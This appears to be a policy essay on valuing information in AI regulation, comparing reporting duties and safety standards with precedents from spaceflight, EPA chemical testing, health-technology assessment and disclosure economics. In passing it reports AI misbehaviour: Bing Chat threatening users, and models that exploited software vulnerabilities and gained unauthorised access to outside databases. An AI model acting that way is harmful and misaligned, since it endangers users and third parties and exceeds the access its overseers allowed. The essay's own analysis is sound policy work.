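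In fairness to ICLE, the safety record is not bad. By May 2025 no passenger, government astronaut or member of the public had died on an American commercial human spaceflight, although a Virgin Galactic test flight killed one crew member in 2014. But there have been few flights. The Congressional Research Service counts one catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, or 2.8%, and none in about 15 orbital flights. If each orbital flight had a 5% chance of catastrophic failure, there would still be a nearly 50% chance of 15 flights without one.

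ICLE also credits the policy with the growth of reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers. That seems generous, because the policy banned only rules about the safety of people on board, and about nine in ten of the operations GAO counted between 2018 and 2023 carried no people.

Spaceflight was also an unusually good place to try waiting, because the passengers knew they were taking a risk and had signed a form about it, and the FAA could still regulate risks to everybody else. Someone harmed in an AI-assisted cyberattack has not agreed to the risk. The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that advised the FAA, judged that even for spaceflight, failing to collect data would be "tantamount to waiting for accidents to happen".

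This history supports the premise that companies won't share enough unless the law requires it, but it gives less support to the premise that lawmakers will respond to the evidence. Congress ordered an expert study to help it decide whether to end the learning period, received a clear recommendation to end it, and then extended the period.

### Acting now

People who want stricter rules also object to collecting evidence first, arguing that calls for more evidence have often served as an excuse for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument with three quotations that are hard to tell apart when their subjects are blacked out. They come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The paper also quotes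 S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the opponents of SB 1047 were wrong. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas in 2024 there was little direct evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties. A demand for evidence can be sincere and reasonable even if it suits an industry. One useful test is whether the people who make that demand later support measures to collect the evidence. Newsom passes this test because he called for an empirical approach when he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. The members of Congress who wrote the letter would have to be judged on what they supported next.

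Casper and colleagues' second objection is that the evidence available to policymakers is biased in ways that collecting more of the same kind won't correct. This objection seems more important than the first for the value of information. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report explaining it. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and openly prejudiced statements by a model are much easier to test for than subtle bias in the way it describes people. Finally, past harms are weak evidence about harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

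They add that much of the research comes from people with a stake in the answer. They say that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article didn't list. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Several of the seventeen also worked on the California Report. This is a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on the industry's goodwill, though not a reason to dismiss either document.

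Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, records of computing power, and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the US federal government one.

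So these critics of evidence-based policy support reporting duties. They expect companies to complain that the information will be used to justify stricter rules later, and they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. The informational justification is meant to work this way, with reported evidence shaping later policy, though opponents call it a slippery slope.

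An argument for adopting binding standards now needs a different basis, which could be that the harm would be irreversible. In the earlier example, irreversibility lowers the threshold for action from 20% to 11%. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a 2006 British government study. It estimated that cutting greenhouse gas emissions would cost about 1% of world output a year, and that doing nothing would cost 5% or more. The review made a firm recommendation based on models of the future, before most of the damage had happened. But it was modeling a fairly well understood physical process, and no one has anything comparable for AI.

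Enough evidence may already have arrived. The California Report of June 2025 described the evidence for the risks of AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as growing but unclear. The Carnegie report of November 2026, by Ziosi et al., says that formerly hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns", and mentions models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such evidence can show both that collecting information first was worthwhile and that it is time to act. A regulator whose estimate has risen well past her threshold should impose the rule without waiting for the next report.

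The historical cases also give little reason to expect lawmakers to respond in time. Tobacco companies did harm by concealing research, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. But independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, the Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, and the first regulation, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet. Similarly, experts were publishing warnings about computer security by 1976, and in 1988 a student's runaway program infected between 5% and 10% of the machines on the internet in a day. The underlying weaknesses remained even after that. In both cases, legislators had enough information to justify doing more than they did, and a reporting duty wouldn't by itself have made them do it.

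### Doing both

A legislature can require both reports and standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their proposal is compatible with anything from light to stringent requirements. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe one way to combine reports and standards in *From Principles to Rules*. They start from assumptions close to the premises above, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators lack expertise and information. But instead of asking only for reports, they would require developers to follow broad safety principles from the start, have regulators and outside experts watch closely how they do it, and turn the principles into more specific rules as knowledge improves.

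American pesticide regulation has worked roughly like this for decades. Regulators evaluate toxicity studies, can register a product conditionally, and re-evaluate it as the science changes. Bommasani and colleagues present this system as a success for both safety and farming. Pesticide regulators can both demand information and act on it, which the readers of most AI reports can't do.

ICLE's own recommendations also point towards a combination, since it wants future AI rules to have expiry dates and compulsory reviews. A rule that lapses unless renewed is easier to undo, which moves the regulator from the second row of the table towards the first, where waiting has no option value. But Congress gave the spaceflight ban an expiry date and then extended it repeatedly, over the objections of the agency that was supposed to take over. Temporary rules on AI could last just as long if some group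 came to depend on them.

Combining the two also means losing some information. A strict standard that kept a type of model off the market would prevent anyone from learning how people use it, which is the best argument for ICLE's preference for experiment. This is less of a problem with a standard that leaves the model in use. Requiring developers to secure model weights, for example, would reduce the risk of theft and still leave plenty to report about how the models behave.

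In practice, legislators may treat reports and standards as substitutes even when they don't have to, as California and New York both seem to have done. If they would otherwise have passed nothing, the informational value of the reporting duty counts in full. But if either legislature would otherwise have passed a safety standard, supporters of reporting have to subtract from that value the protection the standard would have given in the meantime. For a regulator with a prior of 30% in the earlier example, going without the rule means an expected loss of 5 over the full period, which is more than the 80%/20% report was worth to her.

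## How regulators of chemicals and pollution have valued information

Chemical regulators also have to choose between acting on thin evidence and paying for more, and since the 1980s researchers have put dollar values on some of the tests regulators might order. These studies are probably the closest thing to a precedent for valuing reports about AI models. They also show how much a test's value depends on what the regulator would do without it and how long the results would take.

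### Whether a cancer test is worth its price

In a lifetime rodent bioassay, laboratory staff dose rats or mice for most of their lives and then look for tumours. In 1988 the economist Lester Lave and his co-authors compared this test with no testing, using a two-by-two table of whether a chemical causes cancer in people and whether it causes cancer in rodents. They found that for most chemicals the test was not worth its cost. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes their study as a classic.

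This kind of calculation uses the share of chemicals that cause cancer, the test's price and its two error rates, and the cost to society of each kind of mistake. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, one chemical in ten causes cancer and the test has the same error rates as the 80%/20% report discussed earlier.

| Out of 100 chemicals | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Causes cancer | 8 | 2 |
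| Harmless | 18 | 72 |

If leaving a carcinogen on the market costs $10 million and restricting a harmless chemical costs $2 million, a regulator with no test should allow all 100 chemicals, at a total cost of $100 million. With the test, she misses two carcinogens and needlessly restricts 18 harmless chemicals, which costs $56 million. The test therefore saves $440,000 per chemical, so she should not order it if it costs $4 million per chemical. If a chemical were used so widely that both mistakes cost ten times as much, the test would be worth $4.4 million and would just pay for itself, because the price of a rodent study doesn't depend on how many people use the chemical.

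Thompson and Evans (1997), in *The Value of Improved National Exposure Information for Perchloroethylene (Perc)*, applied the method to a single substance, a solvent that dry cleaners use. They estimated what better data on people's exposure would be worth in the context of a national rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had recently issued. The model treated workers, their families, customers and the general public separately. According to Hagiwara and colleagues, the results suggested that learning more about how toxic perc is might be worth more than learning more about who breathes it. Such a finding can help an agency decide which research to fund, although this one came after EPA had issued its rule.

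### Adding the cost of delay

People keep breathing or drinking a chemical while laboratories study it. Hagiwara and colleagues, several of whom worked at EPA, designed their framework to include the harm done during that time. They illustrate it with a hypothetical chemical that can kill and reaches 350 million people, roughly the US population.

They start with a formula for the average risk. People differ in how much of the chemical they take in and in how much they can tolerate, and the framework treats both as lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The share of people harmed is then

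R = Φ( (μ_exp − μ_tox) / √(σ_exp² + σ_tox²) )

where μ_exp and μ_tox are the average logarithms of the dose people receive and the dose that harms them, the two σs measure how widely people vary, and Φ turns the result into a probability. In the example, the typical dose is about 65,000 times smaller than the dose that would harm half the population, which gives a lifetime risk of one in 100 million. If the chemical were ten times as toxic, the formula would give a risk more than 400 times as high.

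Nobody has tested the chemical, so the regulator's prior for its toxicity ranges so widely that the most toxic possibility is ten million times as toxic as the least. At the middle of that range, the chemical would kill about one person every 23 years. But an expected-cost calculation uses the average over the whole range, which is roughly 390 deaths a year. Almost all of those deaths come from the small chance that the chemical is far more toxic than the middle of the range.

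The regulator can choose between two tests. One costs $5,000, takes a year and narrows the range of her estimate to four orders of magnitude. The other costs $5 million, takes five years and narrows the range to two orders of magnitude. After either test, her new estimate is an average of her prior and the test result, with more weight on whichever is more precise.

For each possible result, a decision rule determines how much the regulator reduces exposure. Hagiwara and colleagues then add up the costs over 20 years, discounting future costs by 5% a year and allowing two years for controls to take effect. The costs include the value of the lives lost, at $8.8 million each, and the expense of the controls if the regulator takes it into account.

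The expected value of delayed sample information is what the test result would be worth if it arrived at once, minus the cost of delay. Subtracting the price of the test gives the ENBS. These are the figures for a regulator who does nothing until she has strong evidence of danger:

| $ billion | One-year test | Five-year test |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the result came at once | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| Cost of delay | 2.6 | 13.6 |
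| Value of the delayed result | 28.9 | 23.1 |

The five-year test gives better information, but the deaths during the four extra years of waiting outweigh that advantage. The result reversed when Hagiwara and colleagues gave this regulator a narrower prior, or made her uncertain about exposure as well as toxicity. The five-year test then had the higher net benefit, because the faster, cheaper test too often left her unable to decide.

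### What the regulator does while she waits

Hagiwara and colleagues call the regulator in that table a target-risk decision-maker. She cuts exposure by 90% if she is at least 95% sure that the risk is above a fixed level, here one death per ten million people over a lifetime. If she is at least 95% sure that the risk is below that level, she leaves the chemical alone. Otherwise she asks for more data, and exposure continues. With perfect information, she would act 35% of the time, but she has enough evidence to act only 19% of the time with the five-year test and 6% with the one-year test. The one-year test is still very valuable to her because the few chemicals it catches are the deadliest.

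A benefit-risk decision-maker instead cuts exposure to the level that minimizes the combined cost of deaths and controls. She can do this however uncertain she is. With no test results for the same chemical, she would cut exposure by 73%, reducing the expected combined cost from $44.8 billion to $19.5 billion. She gains about $25 billion by acting on what she already believes, nearly as much as the target-risk regulator gains from the one-year test.

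For her, the one-year test is worth a further $7.0 billion, but the five-year test is worth minus $2.3 billion. The value can be negative because, in this framework, a regulator who orders a test also postpones any controls until the result is in. The loss comes from that delay, so it doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker. If she could impose the 73% cut now and revise it later, she could ignore the result and would lose at most the price of the test.

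For the target-risk regulator, a test's value before subtracting its cost is never negative, because she would have done nothing without it. But this also means that much of the value comes from her refusal to act on weaker evidence. Estimates of what information is worth to a cautious agency may therefore partly reflect the losses caused by its caution.

### EPA's five-day test

EPA then used the framework to evaluate a test of its own, the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP). Laboratory staff dose rats for five days, measure gene activity in a dozen tissues, and look for a dose that causes no coordinated changes that might signal harm. They divide that dose by standard safety factors to estimate how much a person could take in every day for life without appreciable risk of diseases other than cancer.

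The alternative was a two-year rodent study followed by a traditional health assessment. EPA (2023) assumed this would take eight years, four for the study and its evaluation and four for the assessment, and cost $4 million. The five-day test and its assessment take less than a year and cost about $200,000, but EPA assumed their results would be less certain.

The agency's scientists calculated the value of each option for both kinds of regulator under hundreds of combinations of exposure, health costs, control costs and other conditions. The draft figures in the table come from EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023). The final version is *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, June 2024), and *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)* (Harrill, August 2024) presents the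 report's results.

| | Draft, June 2023 | Final results, as presented in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 306 | 360 |
| Benefit-risk regulator | Five-day test best in 81%, no test in 19% | Five-day test best in 82%, no test in 18% |
| Target-risk regulator | No test needed in 9%; five-day test best in 89% to 99% of the rest, depending on the measure | No test in 7.2%; five-day test best in 89% by net benefit and 99% by return per dollar |
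| Gain, benefit-risk regulator | Median difference in ENBS of $47 billion | "Average benefit" of $44 billion |
| Gain, target-risk regulator | Median difference in ENBS of $81 billion | "Average benefit" of $81 billion |

The two-year study was never the best choice for the benefit-risk regulator. Its net benefit was often negative, which means that society would have done better with no test. The next table shows why, using Harrill's figures for three of the nine baseline scenarios. It gives the ENBS in billions of dollars, with medium variation in exposure between people.

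| Average exposure | Benefit-risk: five-day test | Benefit-risk: two-year study | Target-risk: five-day test | Target-risk: two-year study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 100.9 | −25.9 | 217.1 | 134.7 |
| High | −9.8 | −848.9 | 1,403.2 | 668.8 |

For the benefit-risk regulator at medium exposure, an immediate result would be worth about $143 billion from the two-year study and about $112 billion from the five-day test. But the delay costs her $169 billion with the two-year study and only $11 billion with the five-day test. At high exposure she shouldn't wait even for the five-day test, because she already knows enough to justify controls. The two-year study is the better choice for the target-risk regulator when exposure is low, because less harm builds up while she waits and she needs the extra precision to reach a decision.

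These sums are enormous for a test on one chemical because the scenarios assume that the chemical reaches between 33 million and 330 million people and that each case of illness costs between $1,000 and $110,000 a year. At that scale, the price of the test hardly affects its net benefit, whereas price was decisive in the 1988 study. Price matters more to an agency with a fixed budget, which could run 20 five-day tests for the price of one two-year study.

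### What the reviewers questioned

Staff at the EPA research centre behind the five-day test also led the study of its value, so the outside review mattered. The EPA Board of Scientific Counselors was broadly favourable in its *Responses to Charge Questions* (2023). It called the draft an "ambitious and appropriate use" of the method and thought EPA had, if anything, put its own test at a disadvantage by not comparing the two tests on cost and time alone.

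The panel's main reservation was that the assumptions about cost and time largely determined the results, and it asked EPA to vary them more. It also suggested trying distributions other than the lognormal, including ones that handle outliers better. The choice of distribution could matter a lot. In Hagiwara and colleagues' example, the mean number of deaths is about 9,000 times the median, so a modest change in the shape of the tail could change the value of every test.

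The panel also suggested varying the 20-year horizon. A short horizon favours the quick test, because an eight-year process takes up 40% of a 20-year horizon before anyone can act on the results, but only about a tenth of a 75-year one. Harrill's list of inputs includes horizons of 40 and 75 years and traditional assessments that take 6 to 14 years. She calls the preference for the five-day test "remarkably robust" to such changes.

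Another questionable assumption was that a target-risk regulator who acts will cut exposure by 90%. The panel pointed out that EPA's decisions, from air quality standards to toxic waste clean-ups, have reduced exposure by widely varying amounts. Where controls achieve less than 90%, both tests are worth less than the study implies. The panel also warned against using the results to justify abandoning long animal studies elsewhere, since the comparison covered only chemicals with no earlier data.

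### Whether the method has settled real decisions

There is little evidence that value of information analysis has influenced the decisions of chemical and pollution regulators. Yokota and Thompson (2004), in *Value of Information Analysis in Environmental Health Risk Management Decisions*, reviewed the peer-reviewed applications and found them "largely demonstrative thus far". They thought the main barrier was the difficulty of solving models with continuous ranges as inputs instead of a few discrete possibilities. Faster computers have presumably made these models easier to solve since then, but that doesn't require agencies to use the results.

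Several of these analyses were done too late to affect the decisions they covered. Thompson and Evans wrote about perc after EPA had issued its rule. The consulting firm IEc applied the method retrospectively to the federal standards for lead in household dust and soil.

Other studies were closer to decisions that regulators faced. In 2000 EPA asked manufacturers to sponsor staged tests of 23 chemicals to which children might be exposed. The programme needed a way to decide when there was enough information to stop testing, and *Tiered Chemical Testing* (Yokota, Gray and colleagues, 2004) proposed using value of information. *Indoor Air Contamination from Hazardous Waste Sites* (Johnston and MacDonald Gibson, 2015) proposed it for deciding when to stop sampling the air in homes above polluted groundwater, because EPA's guidance didn't specify how many samples were enough. Neither paper reports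 how officials actually decided.

EPA's own case study is the most likely to have influenced a decision. The agency formally adopted the five-day test in March 2024, nine months after the draft report on the test's value and about three months before it posted the final one. The draft had reached almost the same conclusion as the final report, so the analysis may well have helped, although EPA was choosing a testing method and not deciding whether to restrict a particular chemical. Harrill said that the agency aimed to publish three to five of the new assessments a year, while tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce have no traditional toxicity data. Such a low target suggests that EPA did not fully believe each assessment was worth tens of billions of dollars.

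### What carries over to AI

The decision rule is the most useful thing to borrow. Hagiwara and colleagues had to specify what each regulator would do after every possible test result before they could calculate anything. California's SB 53 doesn't specify what finding in a developer's report would lead the state to restrict a model. Until someone specifies this, it is hard to tell whether California resembles the benefit-risk regulator or the target-risk one, and the same report could be worth billions to one and have negative value for the other.

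The chemical studies also support asking for rough information quickly. An incident report that arrives within 15 days may be worth more than a much more accurate audit a year later, provided that someone can act on the report. The studies support concentrating on the largest developers too, if revenue is a reasonable guide to how much harm a model could do. They also count against letting a reporting duty delay safety standards, since postponing controls gave the slower tests their negative values.

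The numbers don't carry over to AI, because nobody has a reference class of AI models whose dangers are already known. EPA based its prior on 1,522 chemicals that scientists had studied, and its exposure estimates on data for 1,578. It could also check the five-day test against slower methods, so it knew roughly how well the quick test predicted their results, though rats are an imperfect guide to people. A literature review found 140 chemicals with gene-activity studies, and for those that also had long-term animal studies, the two methods gave closely correlated results (r = 0.825). For 20 chemicals with existing EPA safe doses, the gene-activity estimate typically differed from the official figure by a factor of about 2.3.

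Knowing a test's error rate can change how an official interprets its result. Johnston and MacDonald Gibson describe an intensively monitored house above polluted groundwater. If the health limit were equal to the long-term average in that house, a single air sample would have missed the problem 59% of the time. An official with only one clean sample could not have known how often such samples miss the problem.

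No one can do the equivalent for catastrophic risks from AI. Measuring how often an evaluation is wrong would require a set of models already known to be either safe or capable of causing a catastrophe, and no such set exists. The prior, and error rates like the 80% and 20% in the earlier example, would have to come from expert judgement. Any reference class would also need constant updating, because developers retrain their models and connect them to new tools, whereas a toxicity study from 1990 still describes the same molecule.

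Reporting duties could help build a reference class for less severe harms that happen often enough to count, such as fraud or small security breaches. Early reports would then be worth more than their effect on any immediate decision, because they would help regulators interpret later reports. EPA's study, by contrast, could draw on decades of animal experiments that others had already paid for.

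## How health systems decide when more evidence is worth buying

Health systems have to decide whether to pay for treatments that companies may have tested for only a few months, and patients need care in the meantime. As a result, health systems have made the value of information a larger part of official practice than chemical regulators have. They have also often approved treatments on the condition that someone collects more evidence, so researchers can count how often that evidence arrived.

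### Two decisions instead of one

In *The irrelevance of inference*, the health economist Karl Claxton (1999) argued that health systems should decide separately whether to use a new treatment and whether to study it further. They should choose the option with the higher expected value on current evidence, then ask whether more research would be worth its cost, given that this choice might be wrong. Uncertainty matters only to the second decision, so a treatment can deserve immediate use and further study at the same time.

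Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, applied this to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The main trial lasted 24 weeks, but the drug's value depended on how long it kept working, so they relied on estimates from 13 clinical experts, which averaged 78 weeks. Valuing a year in full health (a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY) at $50,000, they found an expected net benefit of $1,220 per patient over about four years and a 68% probability that the drug was worth its cost. The conventional statistical standard is at least 95%, so the drug would be rejected. They estimated that rejecting it would cost American patients the equivalent of $1.06 billion.

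The target-risk regulator in the chemical studies, who did nothing until she was 95% sure, would make the same mistake. Claxton and colleagues call a treatment's status as current practice a "historical accident" and see no reason to favour the older treatment. By the same reasoning, a legislature should choose whichever AI policy looks better on present evidence, without favouring non-regulation just because it is the status quo. It should then decide separately whether reports are worth paying for.

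They apply this rule only to choices that don't involve large sunk costs or irreversible effects. They also accept that a decision-maker with a special concern about rare catastrophes would have to build that concern into the measure of benefit.

### From one patient to everyone affected

If uncertainty about a treatment's net benefit follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for one patient is

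EVPI = σ × [ φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d)) ], where d = |μ| / σ

Here φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and Φ(d) is the area to its left. For donepezil, σ was $2,168, which gives about $388 per patient. But research that helps one patient's doctor can help every other doctor at no extra cost, so the figure has to be multiplied by the number of patients whose treatment it could change:

Population EVPI = EVPI per patient × Σ Iₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

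Iₜ is the number of new patients in year t, and r is the discount rate, which gives later patients less weight. Claxton and colleagues counted the equivalent of 872,087 American patients over the drug's useful life, for a total value of $339 million. Learning how long the drug worked would be worth up to $270 million by itself, so the obvious study to buy was a longer trial.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on the treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should provide in England, funded a pilot of the method. *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed six treatments or screening methods. One analysis covered glycoprotein IIb/IIIa antagonists, drugs that stop blood from clotting in patients with unstable angina or certain heart attacks. Giving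 them as part of initial treatment cost about £5,700 per QALY gained, far below the assumed NHS limit of £30,000, so the case for using them was strong.

Resolving the remaining doubt would have been worth £42.97 per patient. For 59,756 patients a year over ten years, the total was £20.0 million at a 6% discount rate. This total varied greatly with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Population EVPI |
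|---|---|
| Base case, ten years of use | £20.0m |
| Five years of use | £11.5m |
| Ten years, counting only trials that reported at six months | £389m |
| Ten years, with the rival drug clopidogrel as another option | £171m |

The best treatment is the same in every row, but leaving out existing trials made new research look about 19 times as valuable as it was. A legislature that ignores what developers already publish, or what outside testers have found, will overvalue a reporting duty in the same way.

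The pilot also found that, in the base case, the only input worth studying on its own was the drugs' effect on deaths among the 95% of patients who didn't have an early procedure to open their arteries. SB 53, by contrast, lists ten topics for a developer's safety framework without ranking them by how likely each is to change a decision.

Across six case studies, EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for a cervical screening technique to £865 million for clopidogrel in stroke patients. A high EVPI isn't enough to justify a study, because no real study provides perfect information. *Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information* (Claxton, 1999) compared four hypothetical cases that had the same expected costs and benefits but differed in what was already known, how much a trial would cost per patient and how many people could benefit. With a unit of health valued at $50,000, the best trial for one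 case had 2,129 patients. For another, the best choice was no trial, even though its EVPI was $9.8 million.

Claxton concluded that regulators waste money when they demand the same standard of evidence for every product. The AI laws can be criticized on the same grounds because they mostly require the same documents from every large developer, regardless of how much outsiders already know about its models.

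ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, published good-practice reports on value-of-information analysis in 2020. *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*, a 2024 study that follows ISPOR's recommendations, updates its estimate of a drug's cost-effectiveness whenever a new trial joins the pooled evidence, so an analyst can ask after each trial whether another is worth running. Portugal has built a similar question into its official process. According to *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal*, each application must include a table of further evidence that could be valuable when the authorities next review the product, and the authorities use the table to formally request that evidence. None of the AI reporting laws requires developers to provide such a table, though it would be easy to add.

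### Between yes and no

When a health system decides on adoption and research separately, it has more choices than accepting or refusing a treatment. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Eckermann and Willan (2007) list three: adopt the treatment without more research, adopt it and run a trial, or delay it and run a trial.

Delay can be the best of these even for a treatment that looks worthwhile, because adoption can hinder further research. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA* calls early adoption a "research killer". Companies lose interest in collecting evidence once they are selling the product, and randomly assigning patients to go without it becomes harder to justify ethically. According to the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, a health system should hold back a treatment that looks cost-effective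 when widespread use would make valuable research harder or commit money that the system couldn't recover. The document, which York wrote to demonstrate its research's influence, credits that research with shaping NICE's 2013 guidance on "only in research" recommendations, which restrict a treatment to patients in a study.

Under managed access in England, the NHS pays for a promising medicine for a limited period while it and the company collect data on specified uncertainties. NICE then appraises the medicine again. The Cancer Drugs Fund covers cancer medicines, and the Innovative Medicines Fund covers others.

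Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has run a programme called coverage with evidence development since 2005. It pays for certain devices and treatments only for patients who take part in an approved study. The Netherlands has had a similar programme for some medicines since 2019, described in *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025). The Dutch authorities check in advance that the proposed study could answer the open question within a fixed period, normally up to seven years and at most 14. An independent institute analyses the data. Before the first patient starts, the company, doctors, patients' representatives and officials sign an agreement that includes a plan for ending coverage.

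### How often the evidence arrived

The longest record comes from a drug regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign, such as shrinking tumours, if the company runs further trials to confirm that patients benefit. From 1992 to 2022 the FDA approved 166 uses of cancer drugs this way. By August 2024, 102 had received full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still undecided, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

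About four in five cases reached a decision, and nearly a quarter of those decisions went against the drug. Evidence has a much better record of affecting permission here than in chemical regulation or commercial spaceflight. Some withdrawals may have had commercial causes, but Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, count 15 withdrawals for lack of benefit among 66 uses approved between 2009 and 2022.

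The evidence was often weaker than the word "confirmed" suggests. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. The FDA had verified the benefit of 51, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival. Confirmatory trials can themselves measure substitutes for the outcomes patients care about. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports this concern, along with complaints about late trials and slow withdrawals.

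Confirmatory trials are often late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their trial deadlines, compared with 4 of 78 in China. It also found that 23 American approvals based on trials without a comparison group had stayed in force for an average of five years before being withdrawn, with one lasting just over ten.

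Medicare's programme has produced plenty of research, but many approved studies have not been completed. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) traced 116 approved studies of 26 items and services. By July 2023, 32 were complete, 14 had been terminated and 16 had an unknown status. Researchers had reported results from 57 studies, some still in progress, and had published 556 papers in all. Clinical guidelines cited many of these papers, but citations don't show whether Medicare changed what it paid for. The paper count can also mislead, because about half the papers came from eight patient registries.

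The Dutch programme has handled few medicines. By April 2025, four had left it, one was in it and another was in preparation. Two of the four moved to normal coverage after 22 months, mostly because of international data. The third lost coverage when the European Union withdrew its authorisation, and the fourth lost coverage because the company stopped making it. The Dutch data don't seem to have been decisive for any of the four, and Versteeg and colleagues say it is too early to judge whether collecting them was useful.

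### Permission as leverage

A company probably produces more evidence when its permission depends on it than when somebody merely asks for it. These medical studies don't prove this, because they don't compare conditions on permission with voluntary requests for similar products. Janda and colleagues say they can't be certain that the Medicare studies would have happened without the programme. The best evidence about voluntary requests comes from commercial spaceflight, where operators volunteered very little.

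How strong a condition is probably matters more than whether one exists. When an insurer pays only for patients in a study, every treatment it pays for adds to the data. Accelerated approval gives a company weaker reasons to hurry, because it can sell the drug while the trial runs late and may lose those sales if the trial fails. A condition also can't guarantee a useful answer if the company can satisfy it with an easy test.

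AI reporting duties are mostly weaker than either arrangement. California can fine a large developer that fails to file a risk summary, but the developer can keep selling its models. In New York, permission to operate depends only on filing the statement of ownership and contacts, so the state can only fine developers that fail to report the information a regulator would most want.

Late evidence is worth less, and evidence that arrives after an approval nobody can withdraw may be worth nothing. All of the £20.0 million in the heart-drug example comes from the chance that the NHS would learn it had chosen the wrong treatment and switch. If this took four years, roughly the median for the withdrawn cancer drugs, only patients in the remaining six years could benefit, and the value would fall to about £10.6 million. If the NHS also switched in only half the cases where the evidence favoured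 it, the value would fall to £5.3 million.

Hospitals and businesses may come to depend on an AI model as doctors and patients do on a drug, which would make it harder to withdraw. The Dutch approach of agreeing on an exit plan before anyone depends on the product could work for models that a developer runs on its own servers, but not for models whose weights it has published, because others will keep their copies. Reports about a published model can still inform decisions about later ones, but York's rule implies that a regulator who needs evidence about the published model itself should ask for it before release.

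## Why developers do not supply the information unprompted

Regulators would have less need to demand evidence if developers had good reasons to volunteer it. Economists have a well-known argument that companies do, at least when they can prove what they say. If that argument held for AI safety, a law against lying would be enough, and California would have needed only SB 53's penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk.

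### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer should assume exactly six. The seller doesn't benefit from being vague, so he gives the exact number, even if he has no competitors and will never see the buyer again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, also argued that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

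Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose five developers have each tested a model, and the models' risk ratings are 1 (lowest), 2, 3, 4 and 5. If all five kept quiet, customers would assume a rating of 3 for each, so the developers rated 1 and 2 would publish. The average among the silent ones would then be 4, so the developer rated 3 would publish too, followed by the one rated 4. Customers could then work out the last rating.

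Real developers disclose far less than this, as their low scores on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index showed.

### Where the argument fails for AI safety

Outsiders often don't know which dangers an AI developer has tested for, whereas Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Suppose there are five more developers who haven't tested their models, and those models have an average risk of 3. The tested developers rated 4 and 5 now stay silent, because customers can't tell them apart from the five untested ones and assume that each of the seven has the group's average risk, about 3.4. Those rated 1, 2 and 3 still publish, because their risk is below that average. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same problem with a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, and finds that some information always stays hidden.

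Developers that haven't run tests would like to prove that they aren't hiding anything. But *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that no private auditor could certify this, because an auditor can't find out whether a company knows something. A government has a better chance, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

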